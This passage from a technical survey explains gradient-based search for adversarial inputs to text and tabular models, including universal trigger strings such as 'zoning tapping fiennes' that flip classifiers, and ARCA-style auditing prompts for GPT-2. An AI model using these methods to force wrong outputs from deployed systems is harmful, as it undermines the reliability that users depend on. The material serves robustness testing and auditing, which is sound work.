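Swapping whole words was much harder than swapping characters. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded common function words and different forms of the same word. Under these rules, they produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The search was powerful on characters because it had many candidates to choose from, but the rules removed most of the candidate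 word swaps. Words with opposite meanings could still pass the similarity test.

### Searching beyond a single seed

The same estimate can find one change that works on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues looked for triggers, short strings of tokens that cause a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any text. They started with a repeated filler word such as "the", averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, and used the average to shortlist replacements for each position. They then used a left-to-right beam search to choose among the replacements by their actual loss on the batch. They also tried projected gradient descent, but the swap estimate converged faster.

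Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the accuracy of a film-review classifier of the time from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had excluded words that express sentiment, so the trigger gives readers no obvious reason to judge a review differently. They also tested three models that classify whether a second sentence follows from a first one, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" at its start cut the accuracy of all three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less, including one that was not used in the search for the trigger. The trigger exposed a shortcut that the models had learned from their training data, where certain words go with certain answers. But "nobody" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, so not every changed answer is clearly an error.

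*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) extended coordinate-wise search to language models that write text. Its program, ARCA, searches for a prompt and an output together. The tester writes a score for the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt that leads to an English continuation, and ARCA adds the log-probability the model gives to the output after the prompt. ARCA updates one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, until the model produces the output and the score is high enough, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

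When the search covers output tokens, the gradient gives only part of the swap estimate. It reflects how an output token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the model was to write that token, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero at the last output token. ARCA gets the token's own likelihood from the model's next-token probabilities, which one forward pass computes exactly for the whole vocabulary, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the estimate.

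Jones and colleagues also changed how the gradient is computed. HotFlip takes it at the current token, whereas ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. They expected this to reduce noise and approximate the loss better far from the current token, and it gave better results in their tests. GlitchMiner instead keeps the ordinary gradient and limits swaps to tokens closer to the current one.

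On GPT-2 and GPT-J, language models now several generations old, ARCA found more examples of the tested behaviours than two earlier search methods did. The prompts were often strange. For example, GPT-2 continued the French prompt "faire affluent lieu versdu" with "is of the poor".

### How much the ranking contributes

Running the model on more candidates makes the search much stronger. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 30% of the tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages and measured GPT-2's average next-token loss, which was 3.92 on the unaltered passages. The loss rose to 8.91 when the search ran the model on only the top-ranked replacement at each position, and to 11.65 when it ran the model on the top 100. A single random replacement at each of the same positions gave a loss of about 8.5, so the top-ranked replacement alone was little better than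 chance. The first few extra candidates helped most, adding about 0.22 each to the loss, while those between the 50th and the 100th added about 0.01 each.

The pattern was similar on all six models they tried, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. With 50 candidates per position, the search beat random replacement every time. On the larger Qwen model, for instance, the loss was 9.80 after the search and 8.61 after random swaps.

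These figures show that choosing replacements carefully helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the gradient. The search tried 50 tokens at each position and kept the best, whereas the random control got a single try. A fairer control would run the model on 50 random tokens and also keep the best. A higher loss also does not necessarily mean the model failed, because text full of unexpected tokens is hard for any model to predict.

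*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the gradient's role, this time on categories. Its method, FEAT, uses the size of the gradient to shortlist features, then runs the model to decide which of them to change. Each shortlisted feature's score is the model's confidence in a wrong class minus its confidence in the right one, averaged over the feature's tries so far, plus a bonus for having had few tries. After a few rounds, FEAT computes a new gradient and a new shortlist. The paper compares FEAT with a version that shortlists features at random. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of model runs in brackets.

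| Data | Most features changed | Gradient shortlist | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97% (887) | 90% (2,057) |
| Network attack logs | 5 | 92% (111) | 74% (2,500) |
| Windows malware signatures | 14 | 91% (5,923) | 87% (9,959) |
| Patients' diagnosis codes | 6 | 94% (20) | 94% (7,108) |

The gradient shortlist reduced the number of model runs on all four datasets and raised the success rate on three. On the fourth, the diagnosis codes, the success rate didn't change, but the number of runs fell by more than 99%. The gradient was less useful without a careful search afterward. GradAttack, an older method that uses gradients to pick candidates but doesn't check how they combine with earlier changes, succeeded on only 59% of the network logs.

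FEAT deliberately uses no knowledge of the subject, so these rates count changed predictions rather than valid tests. Each network record is a sequence of 20 log entries, and FEAT can replace an entry with any of 1,103 others, whether or not the new sequence could occur. With medical records, changing a diagnosis may also change the patient's real risk of heart failure, which is what the model has to predict. (Some methods for tables instead add up the gradients over several steps before they change a category, as a later section explains.)

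### ADAPT and its test of the estimate

The most direct test of the ranking comes from research on the internals of language models. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, each of which ideally responds to one thing, such as text about magnets. Others have applied this kind of search to safety-trained chat models, but *ADAPT* uses it to find out what each feature represents. It therefore scores text by how strongly it activates the feature, and a high score does not mean the model made an error.

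To test the estimate on 50 features, they went back to the intermediate texts from an earlier search. At each stage, they drew 64 candidates from the 1,024 swaps that the gradient ranked highest and another 64 from words to which the model assigned high probability. They then ran the model on each candidate and recorded which ones increased the activation.

The improving swaps were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 gradient ranks, so a swap near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. An accurate estimate would have put most of them near the top. The few very good swaps did tend to be there, and the best-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The near-even spread is a strong reason to run the model on many candidates, and it fits what Chan and colleagues found when they lengthened the shortlist.

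The even spread applies only within the top 1,024 tokens, a small part of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the better-ranked part, so the gradient does help narrow the search. But among the words that the model itself proposed, many improving swaps were at the very bottom of the gradient ranking. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

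The outcome also depended on chance and on the starting text. When the researchers ran the same gradient search several times from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text generated by the model led to better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

The paper's own method, ADAPT, combines gradient swaps with other moves to make up for these weaknesses. It starts with a gradient-free beam search that adds likely next words to the end of a text or inserts likely words in the middle. It then changes the best texts over 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses with equal probability between swaps ranked by the gradient and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions, and it runs the model on 32 candidates per text. ADAPT keeps the texts in three separate groups and reserves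 places for the best of each, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. A penalty for unlikely text grows during the search.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with three earlier methods on 486 features from six layers of the model. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG, which uses only gradient-ranked swaps, on 70.4% of the features. It beat BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients, on 84.0%, and EPO, which mixes gradient swaps with other edits and a preference for fluent text, on 78.6%. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which suggests that gradient-ranked swaps and beam search fail on different features.

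Three people, one of them an author, also rated how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. They rated ADAPT's texts significantly higher than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not clearly change its ratings, and heavier penalties lowered the activations it reached.

These results come from one small model. They also compare whole methods, so they don't show how much each part of ADAPT contributes. Some of the features respond to a single token, which makes them unusually hard to find by following the gradient. The swap estimate may be more accurate for a smoother score, such as the loss of a sentiment classifier. A tester can check this with little extra work by recording the gradient rank of every swap that succeeds.

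## Replacing a discrete choice with a continuous one

Swap ranking keeps every input real and uses the gradient only to suggest the next change. Another approach makes the choice of token or category continuous, follows the gradient as if the input were an image, and converts the result into a real input at the end. The continuous problem is called a relaxation of the discrete one.

### Mixtures of tokens

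In a relaxed text, position $i$ holds a probability vector $\pi_i$ instead of a single token. The vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, no entry is negative, and the entries add up to 1. The model reads the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these entries:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

If $\pi_i$ is one-hot, the average is the embedding of one token, so the relaxed problem still contains every real text. In the four-word vocabulary from earlier, a position that is 70% "good" and 30% "dull" has the embedding $0.7 \times (0.6, 0.5) + 0.3 \times (0.6, -0.1) = (0.6, 0.32)$. No word has this embedding, but the model can process it, and the loss changes smoothly as weight moves from one word to the other. A one-hot table column needs no averaging, because the model takes a mixture such as (0.7, 0.3, 0) directly as its three entries for home status.

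The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three categories it is a triangle, with a real category at each corner and mixtures everywhere else. Since the corners are part of the triangle, the best relaxed input always scores at least as well as the best real one. It often scores better, which is the main weakness of the approach.

### The rounding gap

Suppose a position can hold one of two tokens, A or B, and $p$ is the weight on A. The search minimises the loss $(p - 0.5)^2$, which reaches 0 at $p = 0.5$. But the final input must contain a real token, so $p$ must be 1 for A or 0 for B, and either choice gives a loss of 0.25. The rounding gap is the difference between the loss of the relaxed input and the loss of the real input, here 0.25.

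The best point of the relaxed problem is $p = 0.5$, so smaller steps or more restarts don't help. The gap exists because a neural network's output for the average of two embeddings generally differs from the average of its outputs for each embedding. Developers also usually train text models only on real tokens, so a model's behaviour on a mixture of two tokens may have little to do with its behaviour on either one.

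### Three kinds of continuous search

**Free movement in embedding space** shifts each embedding in the direction of the gradient, then returns to the nearest token. As the earlier example of "good" and "dull" showed, a short step rounds back to the original word and a long one may land on its opposite. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared six methods for text and rated one of this kind lowest for success, although it was fast.

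Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) made a more recent comparison, on machine translation, in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*. They counted an attack as successful if it halved a translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On 1,000 English sentences, Seq2Sick, which optimises in embedding space, succeeded against an English–French model 28.1% of the time. Their own method, which optimises probabilities over tokens, succeeded 71.8% of the time. In an English–German example, Seq2Sick replaced "its discussions" with "its fossil" in a sentence about what a working group wanted to continue. Part of the difference in success rates may come from the set-up, because the new method kept the worst translation from 100 sampled sentences, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues had to adapt Seq2Sick from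 a different purpose.

**Movement on the simplex.** The search changes the weights in $\pi_i$ but keeps them on the simplex, so it can produce only mixtures of permitted tokens. One way to keep them there is to project after each step by subtracting the same number from every entry and setting negative results to zero. The invalid home status (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) from the loan record adds up to 1.3, and subtracting 0.1 from each entry gives the valid mixture (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). At the end, the tester keeps the category with the largest weight, here "rent". The rounding gap remains because the model still receives mixtures throughout the search.

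**Optimising a distribution.** The vector $\pi_i$ can also be treated as a probability distribution from which real tokens are sampled. The search then adjusts the probabilities to optimise the average loss of the sampled inputs. In the two-token example, the average is $0.25p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25$ for every $p$, so the false optimum at 0.5 disappears. With one position to fill, the average loss is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its best value at a corner, where one real token has probability 1.

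Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that computing the exact gradient of this average requires one run of the model for each possible value. That is practical for one column with three categories, but 20 positions with 50 candidates each have $50^{20}$ combinations. Drawing a few inputs at random requires far fewer runs, but backpropagation cannot carry the gradient through a random draw, because the draw jumps from one token to another.

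### The Gumbel-softmax

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) avoids this problem by separating the randomness from the probabilities. For each token $j$, the program draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes $g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j)$, known as Gumbel noise. If it adds this noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, it picks each token with exactly its probability under $\pi$.

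Picking the highest total is still a jump. The method replaces it with the softmax, a smooth function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$y_j = \frac{\exp((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp((\ln \pi_k + g_k)/\tau)}$$

The noise does not depend on $\pi$, so the gradient can run from the loss through $y$ back to the probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how close the weights are to a one-hot vector.

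Suppose a draw over the four-word vocabulary has probabilities of 0.1 for "film", 0.1 for "was", 0.5 for "good" and 0.3 for "dull", and uses the random numbers 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Token | Probability | Noise | ln π + noise | Weight at τ = 5 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1 | −0.19 | −2.49 | 0.197 | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.67 | −1.63 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.000 |
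| good | 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.17 | 0.256 | 0.217 | 0.000 |
| dull | 0.3 | 1.03 | −0.17 | 0.313 | 0.588 | 1.000 |

"Good" has the highest probability, but "dull" received the most noise and has the highest score in this sample. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's input is almost exactly "dull", while at 5 it is a nearly even blend of all four words.

At a low temperature, most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one. If a token has weight $w$, a small change in its total changes $w$ at a rate of $w(1-w)/\tau$. For "dull", this rate is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0005 at 0.1. If two tokens had nearly tied, the rate at 0.1 would have been about 2.5. Jang and colleagues therefore started with a high temperature and lowered it gradually, in one set of experiments never below 0.5. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses the same minimum. Both works trained models this way, but the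 method applies directly to searching for inputs.

### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo et al., 2021) applied the Gumbel-softmax to transformers with a method named GBDA. GBDA keeps a table of adjustable numbers, with one row per text position and one column per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities. Every number starts at zero except those for the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives each original token a starting probability of about 84% or 99%.

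GBDA minimises the average of three terms over random draws:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot (1 - \text{BERTScore})$$

The first is the score of the right class minus the score of the best wrong class, plus a safety margin, and it stops at zero once the wrong class leads by that margin. The NLL, or negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable a language model finds the text, so it penalises text that isn't fluent. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. It matches each token of the seed with the most similar token in the new text, comparing embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, and gives rare words more weight. All three terms accept mixtures of tokens, so the search can follow their combined gradient. (The next section discusses such penalty terms in general.)

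The program takes 100 steps with ten draws each. It then draws up to 100 real texts from the finished distribution and stops at the first one that the model gets wrong. It needs these final draws because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the model still gets some real texts right even when the relaxed loss is low.

"Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers" reports tests of GBDA on three transformers from 2018 and 2019, GPT-2, BERT and XLM. On four collections of articles and reviews, the models labelled 88% to 99% of the original texts correctly. Their robust accuracy, which is their accuracy after an attack has tried to change their answers, was 0.1% to 7.6%. Generating one example took about 20 seconds.

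A distribution optimised on one model can also supply tests for others. When the researchers optimised one on GPT-2 and tried texts drawn from it on a BERT news classifier, robust accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 tries. BERT-Attack, a black-box search run on BERT itself, reached 10.6% after 213. The 107 tries don't include optimising the distribution.

The fluency term visibly helped keep non-words out of the text. Without it, a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Commission came out with "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the item used real words, although it mentioned a "eurozone Union" and accession talks with Barcelona.

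Neither term guarantees that the right answer stays the same. In one published success, the first of two sentences about pesticides says that concentrations should not exceed official values "where available", and the second says there is no assigned value. The dataset labels this pair a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the model then classified the second sentence as following from the first. That answer is at least defensible because the change removed the word that made the sentences conflict.

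Converting tokens back to text causes another, smaller gap. GBDA might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from the ones the search selected. This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies already account for it.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also adjusts far more numbers than necessary. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, it adjusts three million numbers, although a successful test usually changes only a few words.

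### TextGrad

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of variables by separating the choice of where to change the text from the choice of what to put there. For each position $i$, a variable $z_i$ is 1 if the search changes the token and 0 if it doesn't. A second set of variables, $u_{ij}$, selects one replacement from a short list. A masked language model, which predicts words from their context, supplies the candidates. The program then removes antonyms and word fragments from the list, and leaves common function words in the text unchanged. With 50 candidates for each of 20 tokens, the search has 1,020 variables, whereas GBDA would have 600,000 with a vocabulary of 30,000.

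TextGrad relaxes both sets of variables to values between 0 and 1, under two conditions:

$$\sum_i z_i \le k, \qquad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The first constraint limits the number of changes to $k$, and the second makes the candidate weights at each position add up to 1. Both constraints are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points. The projection is again a subtraction followed by clipping, which makes PGD usable on text. For example, if $k = 1$ and a gradient step gives $z = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$, subtracting 0.3 and clipping at zero gives $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$.

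At every step, TextGrad treats the relaxed values as probabilities and draws 20 real texts from them, so the model never receives a mixture. With $z = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$, TextGrad would change the first token in about 60% of the draws and the second in about 40%. It runs the model on these texts, averages the gradients, and uses the average to update the relaxed values. Because the draws are random, a single text can exceed the limit of $k$ changes even though the probabilities satisfy it.

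After 20 steps the program draws 20 more texts and keeps the most fluent of those that fool the model. If none fool it, the program starts again from a different point, up to ten times. The loss has two parts, one for the wrong answer and one for fluency. The first drops to zero as soon as the model is wrong, after which the search only improves fluency.

On film reviews, TextGrad changed a BERT classifier's answer 93.5% of the time and took 3.7 seconds per text, while GBDA changed it 85.7% of the time and took 11.4 seconds. The effect of the relaxation itself is easier to see when TextGrad is compared with a greedy search over the same candidate lists, which Hou and colleagues also ran. They also removed parts of TextGrad to see what each contributes. All the success rates below are for BERT.

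| Data | TextGrad | Without restarts | Without restarts or sampling | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% | 87.8% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| Sentence pairs (QNLI) | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% | 68.0% |
| News (AG News) | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% | 60.4% |

Without sampling, the success rate fell by a further 6 to 15 percentage points, and the relaxed search did worse than the greedy one on all five datasets. With sampling but no restarts, it beat the greedy search on four. Continuous optimisation therefore beat a simple discrete search here only when progress was measured on real texts.

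The success rates also count every changed answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. When four people labelled 100 film reviews altered by TextGrad, their labels matched the original ones only 43.5% of the time, compared with 39.75% for the rival method BAE-R. There were only two possible labels, so in more than half of these judgements the person agreed with the model's new answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 93.5% success rate overstates how often the model was wrong.

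### What it costs to close the gap

**Lowering the temperature** brings the relaxed score closer to the loss of real tokens. In the earlier two-token example, with both tokens equally likely, the average loss of the soft draws is 0.083 at a temperature of 1, 0.143 at 0.5 and 0.225 at 0.1, while both real tokens have a loss of 0.25. A lower temperature also makes the gradient erratic, as described above, so the search needs more draws or smaller steps.

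**An entropy term** penalises mixtures of tokens. The entropy $-\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$ is zero for a one-hot vector and largest for an even mixture. Adding $\lambda$ times the entropy to the two-token loss raises the loss at $p = 0.5$ from 0 to $0.69\lambda$ and leaves it at 0.25 for the real tokens, so the real tokens have the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.36. However, $p = 0.5$ remains a local minimum until $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, and a search that starts there will stay there. If $\lambda$ is too large, the term favours any single token so strongly that the search can settle on a bad one that happens to be ahead early on. Jang and colleagues note that learning the temperature during training acts as a form of entropy control, but neither GBDA nor TextGrad includes an entropy term, so there is little evidence on how well one works for test generation.

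**Sampling many inputs** is the simplest remedy. If only 2% of the texts drawn from a distribution fool the model, 100 draws include at least one success 87% of the time. A high success rate after 100 draws therefore doesn't show that a typical draw succeeds. Each draw also requires running the model. In the translation experiments, finding the distribution took 2.9 seconds per sentence, and producing 100 samples took another 4.8 seconds.

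**Scoring real inputs during the search**, as TextGrad does, removes the gap between relaxed and real inputs from the loss. The usual method is the straight-through estimator, which gives the model a one-hot vector but computes the gradient as if the vector were soft. TextGrad runs 20 steps with 20 texts each, which takes 400 forward and backward passes before any restart.

The error is then in the gradient rather than the loss. Wang and Bui describe an earlier proof that, on average, the basic straight-through gradient replaces the true difference in loss between two categories with a first-order approximation. This is the swap estimate from the previous section, so it has the same weakness over long jumps. In the two-token example, the slope at A is 1, so the estimate predicts that switching to B will lower the loss by 1. Switching actually leaves the loss unchanged, and at B the estimate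 predicts the same decrease for switching back to A.

Averaging the slopes at both ends gives the correct answer, zero, in this example. The ReinMax estimator applies this idea, but its gradients vary more from draw to draw. In one experiment on a model trained to generate images, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through.

### Categorical columns, and when to try everything

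For categorical features, a probability distribution avoids much of the trouble with embeddings because there is no nearest word to find. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives each feature of a record its own probability vector and uses the Gumbel-softmax to maximise the average loss. The method, PCAA, also has to keep the number of changed features low. Because a count has no gradient, PCAA instead penalises the sum of $-\ln \pi_{i,\text{seed}}$ over all features, where $\pi_{i,\text{seed}}$ is the probability that feature $i$ keeps its original value.

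For small probabilities of change, this sum is close to the expected number of changes. If each of 20 features has a 5% chance of changing, the expected number is 1 and the sum is 1.03. The two diverge as the probabilities grow. A feature with a 90% chance of changing adds 0.9 to the expected number but 2.3 to the sum, so limiting the sum only loosely limits the number of changes. Xu and colleagues tried several limits and drew 100 records for each, counting a success if any draw fooled the model within the permitted number of changes.

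They compared PCAA with searches that use no relaxation, and the table below gives the success rates and average running times. The "all combinations" search first ranks the features by changing them one at a time, then tries every combination of values for the top few. The greedy search ranks features the same way but doesn't try the combinations.

| Data | Changes allowed | All combinations | Greedy | PCAA |
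|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs: 20 features, 1,103 values | 2 | 81.2% (2,028 s) | 71.3% (38 s) | 80.5% (14 s) |
| Network logs | 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2% (43 s) | 96.6% (15 s) |
| Gene sequences: 60 features, 5 values | 2 | 79.0% (1.0 s) | 74.4% (0.9 s) | 79.3% (2.8 s) |
| Gene sequences | 5 | 92.6% (8.3 s) | 83.7% (0.9 s) | 92.9% (3.0 s) |

Trying all combinations of $\varepsilon$ changes to $n$ features with $d$ values each takes on the order of $nd + d^{\varepsilon}$ model runs. For two changes, that is about 325 runs on the gene sequences and 1.2 million on the network logs, where three changes would take over a billion. On the gene sequences, PCAA's success rate stayed within half a percentage point of the full search's. PCAA was slower than the full search for up to three changes, about as fast at four, and faster at five.

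PCAA draws each feature independently, as GBDA does with tokens, so it can produce records that make no sense. Suppose the two best changes to a payment record are France with euros and Japan with yen, and PCAA gives each country and each currency a probability of one half. Half of the draws will then pair France with yen or Japan with euros. The problem shrinks as the search settles on one value per feature, and the distributions Xu and colleagues show do have one clearly dominant value. But nothing in the objective prevents impossible combinations. For the gene sequences, nobody checked whether a changed sequence still had its original label.

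When a table has only a few categories, enumeration is the better choice because it has no rounding gap and always finds the worst combination. In the loan record, home status has three options and the term has two, so the tester can build all six records, recompute each instalment and run the model six times. If the loan amount may change as well, the tester can run a separate gradient search on the amount for each of the six. Even five columns with four categories each have only 1,024 combinations, which most tabular models can process quickly. Relaxation becomes worthwhile when there are millions of combinations.

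Trying the options directly can also work for text if the tester changes only a few words and picks replacements from a small list. Yang and colleagues allowed 500 replacement words and changed two words in each film review. Their greedy search needs roughly 1,300 model runs for a review of average length, and it cut the classifier's accuracy by 75%. Their relaxed alternative uses the Gumbel-softmax to train a separate network that chooses which words to change and what to replace them with. It cut accuracy by only 25%, but it was the fastest method they timed, even counting the training. The extra speed may justify the weaker results for a tester who has to process millions of texts, but there is little reason to accept them for a few hundred seeds.

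## Turning constraints into penalties in the loss

PCAA's objective did not prevent it from pairing France with yen. A tester can discourage such records by adding a penalty to the loss for each rule a record breaks. GBDA's fluency and similarity terms are a loose version of this, since they encode preferences about text. The penalties in this section encode exact rules, such as an equation between columns, which a record either satisfies or breaks.

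### From rules to distances

The rule $a \le b$ becomes the penalty $\max(a-b, 0)$, which is zero if the rule holds and otherwise equals the excess of $a$ over $b$. The rule $a = b$ becomes $|a-b|$. If a record must satisfy two rules, the tester adds their penalties, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are zero. If either rule is enough, the tester multiplies the penalties or takes the smaller one, since both results are zero when at least one rule holds.

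The invalid loan record from earlier had an amount of 12,000, a term of 41 months, a home status of (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and an instalment of 350. It incurs these penalties:

| Rule | Minimum for "or" | Product for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Instalment = amount / term | 350 − 292.68 = 57.32 | 57.32 |
| Term is 36 or 60 | 5 | 5 × 19 = 95 |
| Each home entry is 0 or 1 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.69 |
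| Home entries add up to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 63.72 | 153.31 |

For the same record, the instalment equation makes up 90% of the total with the minimum, while the term rule makes up 62% with the product.

### Probabilistic soft logic and DL2

Researchers turned logic into losses before they used the idea for testing. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler et al., 2015) describes a language for reasoning about uncertain facts, such as who trusts whom in a social network. Probabilistic soft logic uses the rules of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement's truth value can be any number from 0 to 1 and the truth of "A or B" is the sum of the two values, capped at 1. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its truth is $\min(1-a+b, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. The penalty is the shortfall from full truth, $\max(a-b, 0)$. If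 A is 0.9 true and B is 0.4 true, the penalty is 0.5.

The capped sum suits vague facts but not strict alternatives. If A and B are each 0.6 true, the capped sum makes "A or B" completely true. A loan term, for example, must equal one of its two permitted values, and being fairly close to both does not satisfy the constraint.

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, replaced the 0-to-1 scale with distances, using a sum for "and" and a product for "or". They proved that the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. They also gave an example where soft logic provides no direction. Suppose two values must both equal 1 and currently equal 0.2. The Łukasiewicz formula for "and" is $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1, 0)$, which is zero here and stays zero after any small change, so its gradient is zero. DL2's loss is $|0.2-1| + |0.2-1| = 1.6$, and its gradient shows that raising either value reduces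 the loss.

The example depends on writing the two conditions as one formula. Bach and colleagues sum a separate term for each rule, so entering "$x_0$ is true" and "$x_1$ is true" as separate rules would also give a useful gradient.

DL2's penalties can also lack a useful gradient. The penalty for breaking "$a$ is not equal to $b$" is a constant $\xi$ when the two are equal and zero otherwise, so it has no slope. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that the size of $\xi$ made little difference in DL2's experiments, but the missing slope can matter. DL2 builds "less than" from "at most" and "not equal", and rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". For example, a rule might require any web address that contains "http" to contain a slash. An address with two occurrences of "http" and no slash has a penalty of $2\xi$. The gradient points toward removing "http"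 but is zero for the number of slashes, even though adding one slash would satisfy the rule. Replacing "less than" with "less by at least a tiny margin" restores the slope.

Researchers have since proposed several of these translations, so *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common language for defining and comparing them.

Fischer and colleagues used DL2 both to train networks and to search for inputs. For example, a tester could ask for an image that a network classifies as a truck and whose largest pixel change from a given deer photograph is between 5 and 25. They wrote 18 query templates and ran ten versions of each on five image datasets, with a limit of two minutes per query. DL2 usually found an answer, mostly within 40 seconds. Nobody knows whether the queries it failed have answers. They ran no queries on text or tables.

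### How the formula and the column scales change the gradient

For a term of 41 months, the minimum formula has a slope of 1 and the product formula a slope of 14, and both push the term down towards 36. At 48 months, halfway between the permitted values, the product has a slope of zero and gives the search no direction. The minimum has a kink there, so whether the search moves up or down depends on how the software handles ties.

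The instalment equation involves three columns, each with its own gradient entry, and the entries depend on the units. The table below compares the entries in the original units with those for columns rescaled to the range 0 to 1, assuming amounts from 1,000 to 41,000, terms from 36 to 60 and instalments from 0 to 1,200.

| Column | Slope of the penalty, original units | Slope, rescaled columns |
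|---|---|---|
| Amount | −0.024 | −976 |
| Term | 7.14 | 171 |
| Instalment | 1 | 1,200 |

In the original units, a gradient step repairs the equation mainly by shortening the term. After rescaling, it mainly lowers the instalment and raises the amount. Both repairs are legitimate, but they produce different test inputs.

Scale also determines which penalty the search reduces first. In original units, the instalment penalty of 57.32 is about 11 times the term penalty of 5. If the tester divides each distance by the range of its column, the penalties become 0.05 and 0.21, and the term penalty is about four times as large. Fischer and colleagues observed the same problem when they combined a limit on the size of a change with a rule about a network's output. Because the two parts of the loss had different magnitudes, the optimiser greedily reduced one and neglected the other.

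How a constraint is written can matter as much as its scale. A limit on the largest change to any pixel gives a gradient only for the pixel that changed most. Fischer and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent set of limits, one per pixel, which gives a gradient for every pixel over the limit, and their searches then ran much faster.

### CGDTest

CGDTest, which Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2023), in *CGDTest*, presented, applies these penalties to testing. The tester supplies a network, a label $y$ that the network should wrongly give, a step size $\alpha$ and a set of rules. The algorithm has 13 lines:

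- Line 1 translates the rules into a single constraint loss.
- Line 2 fills the input $x$ with random numbers.
- Line 3 starts a loop, and lines 4 to 6 end it if the network outputs $y$ and the constraint loss is zero.
- Lines 7 and 8 compute the constraint loss and the classification loss, which is low when the network outputs $y$.
- Lines 9 and 10 compute the gradient of each loss with respect to $x$.
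- Line 11 subtracts $\alpha$ times the sum of the two gradients from $x$.
- Line 12 closes the loop, and line 13 returns $x$.

The search starts from random numbers, so the result resembles the seed only if a rule requires it. Unlike the listing, the implementation starts from a batch of inputs that already satisfy the input rules, adds noise to escape local minima and stops if it reaches a time limit. Nagisetty and colleagues also suggest separate weights for the two gradients and a small tolerance instead of an exact zero.

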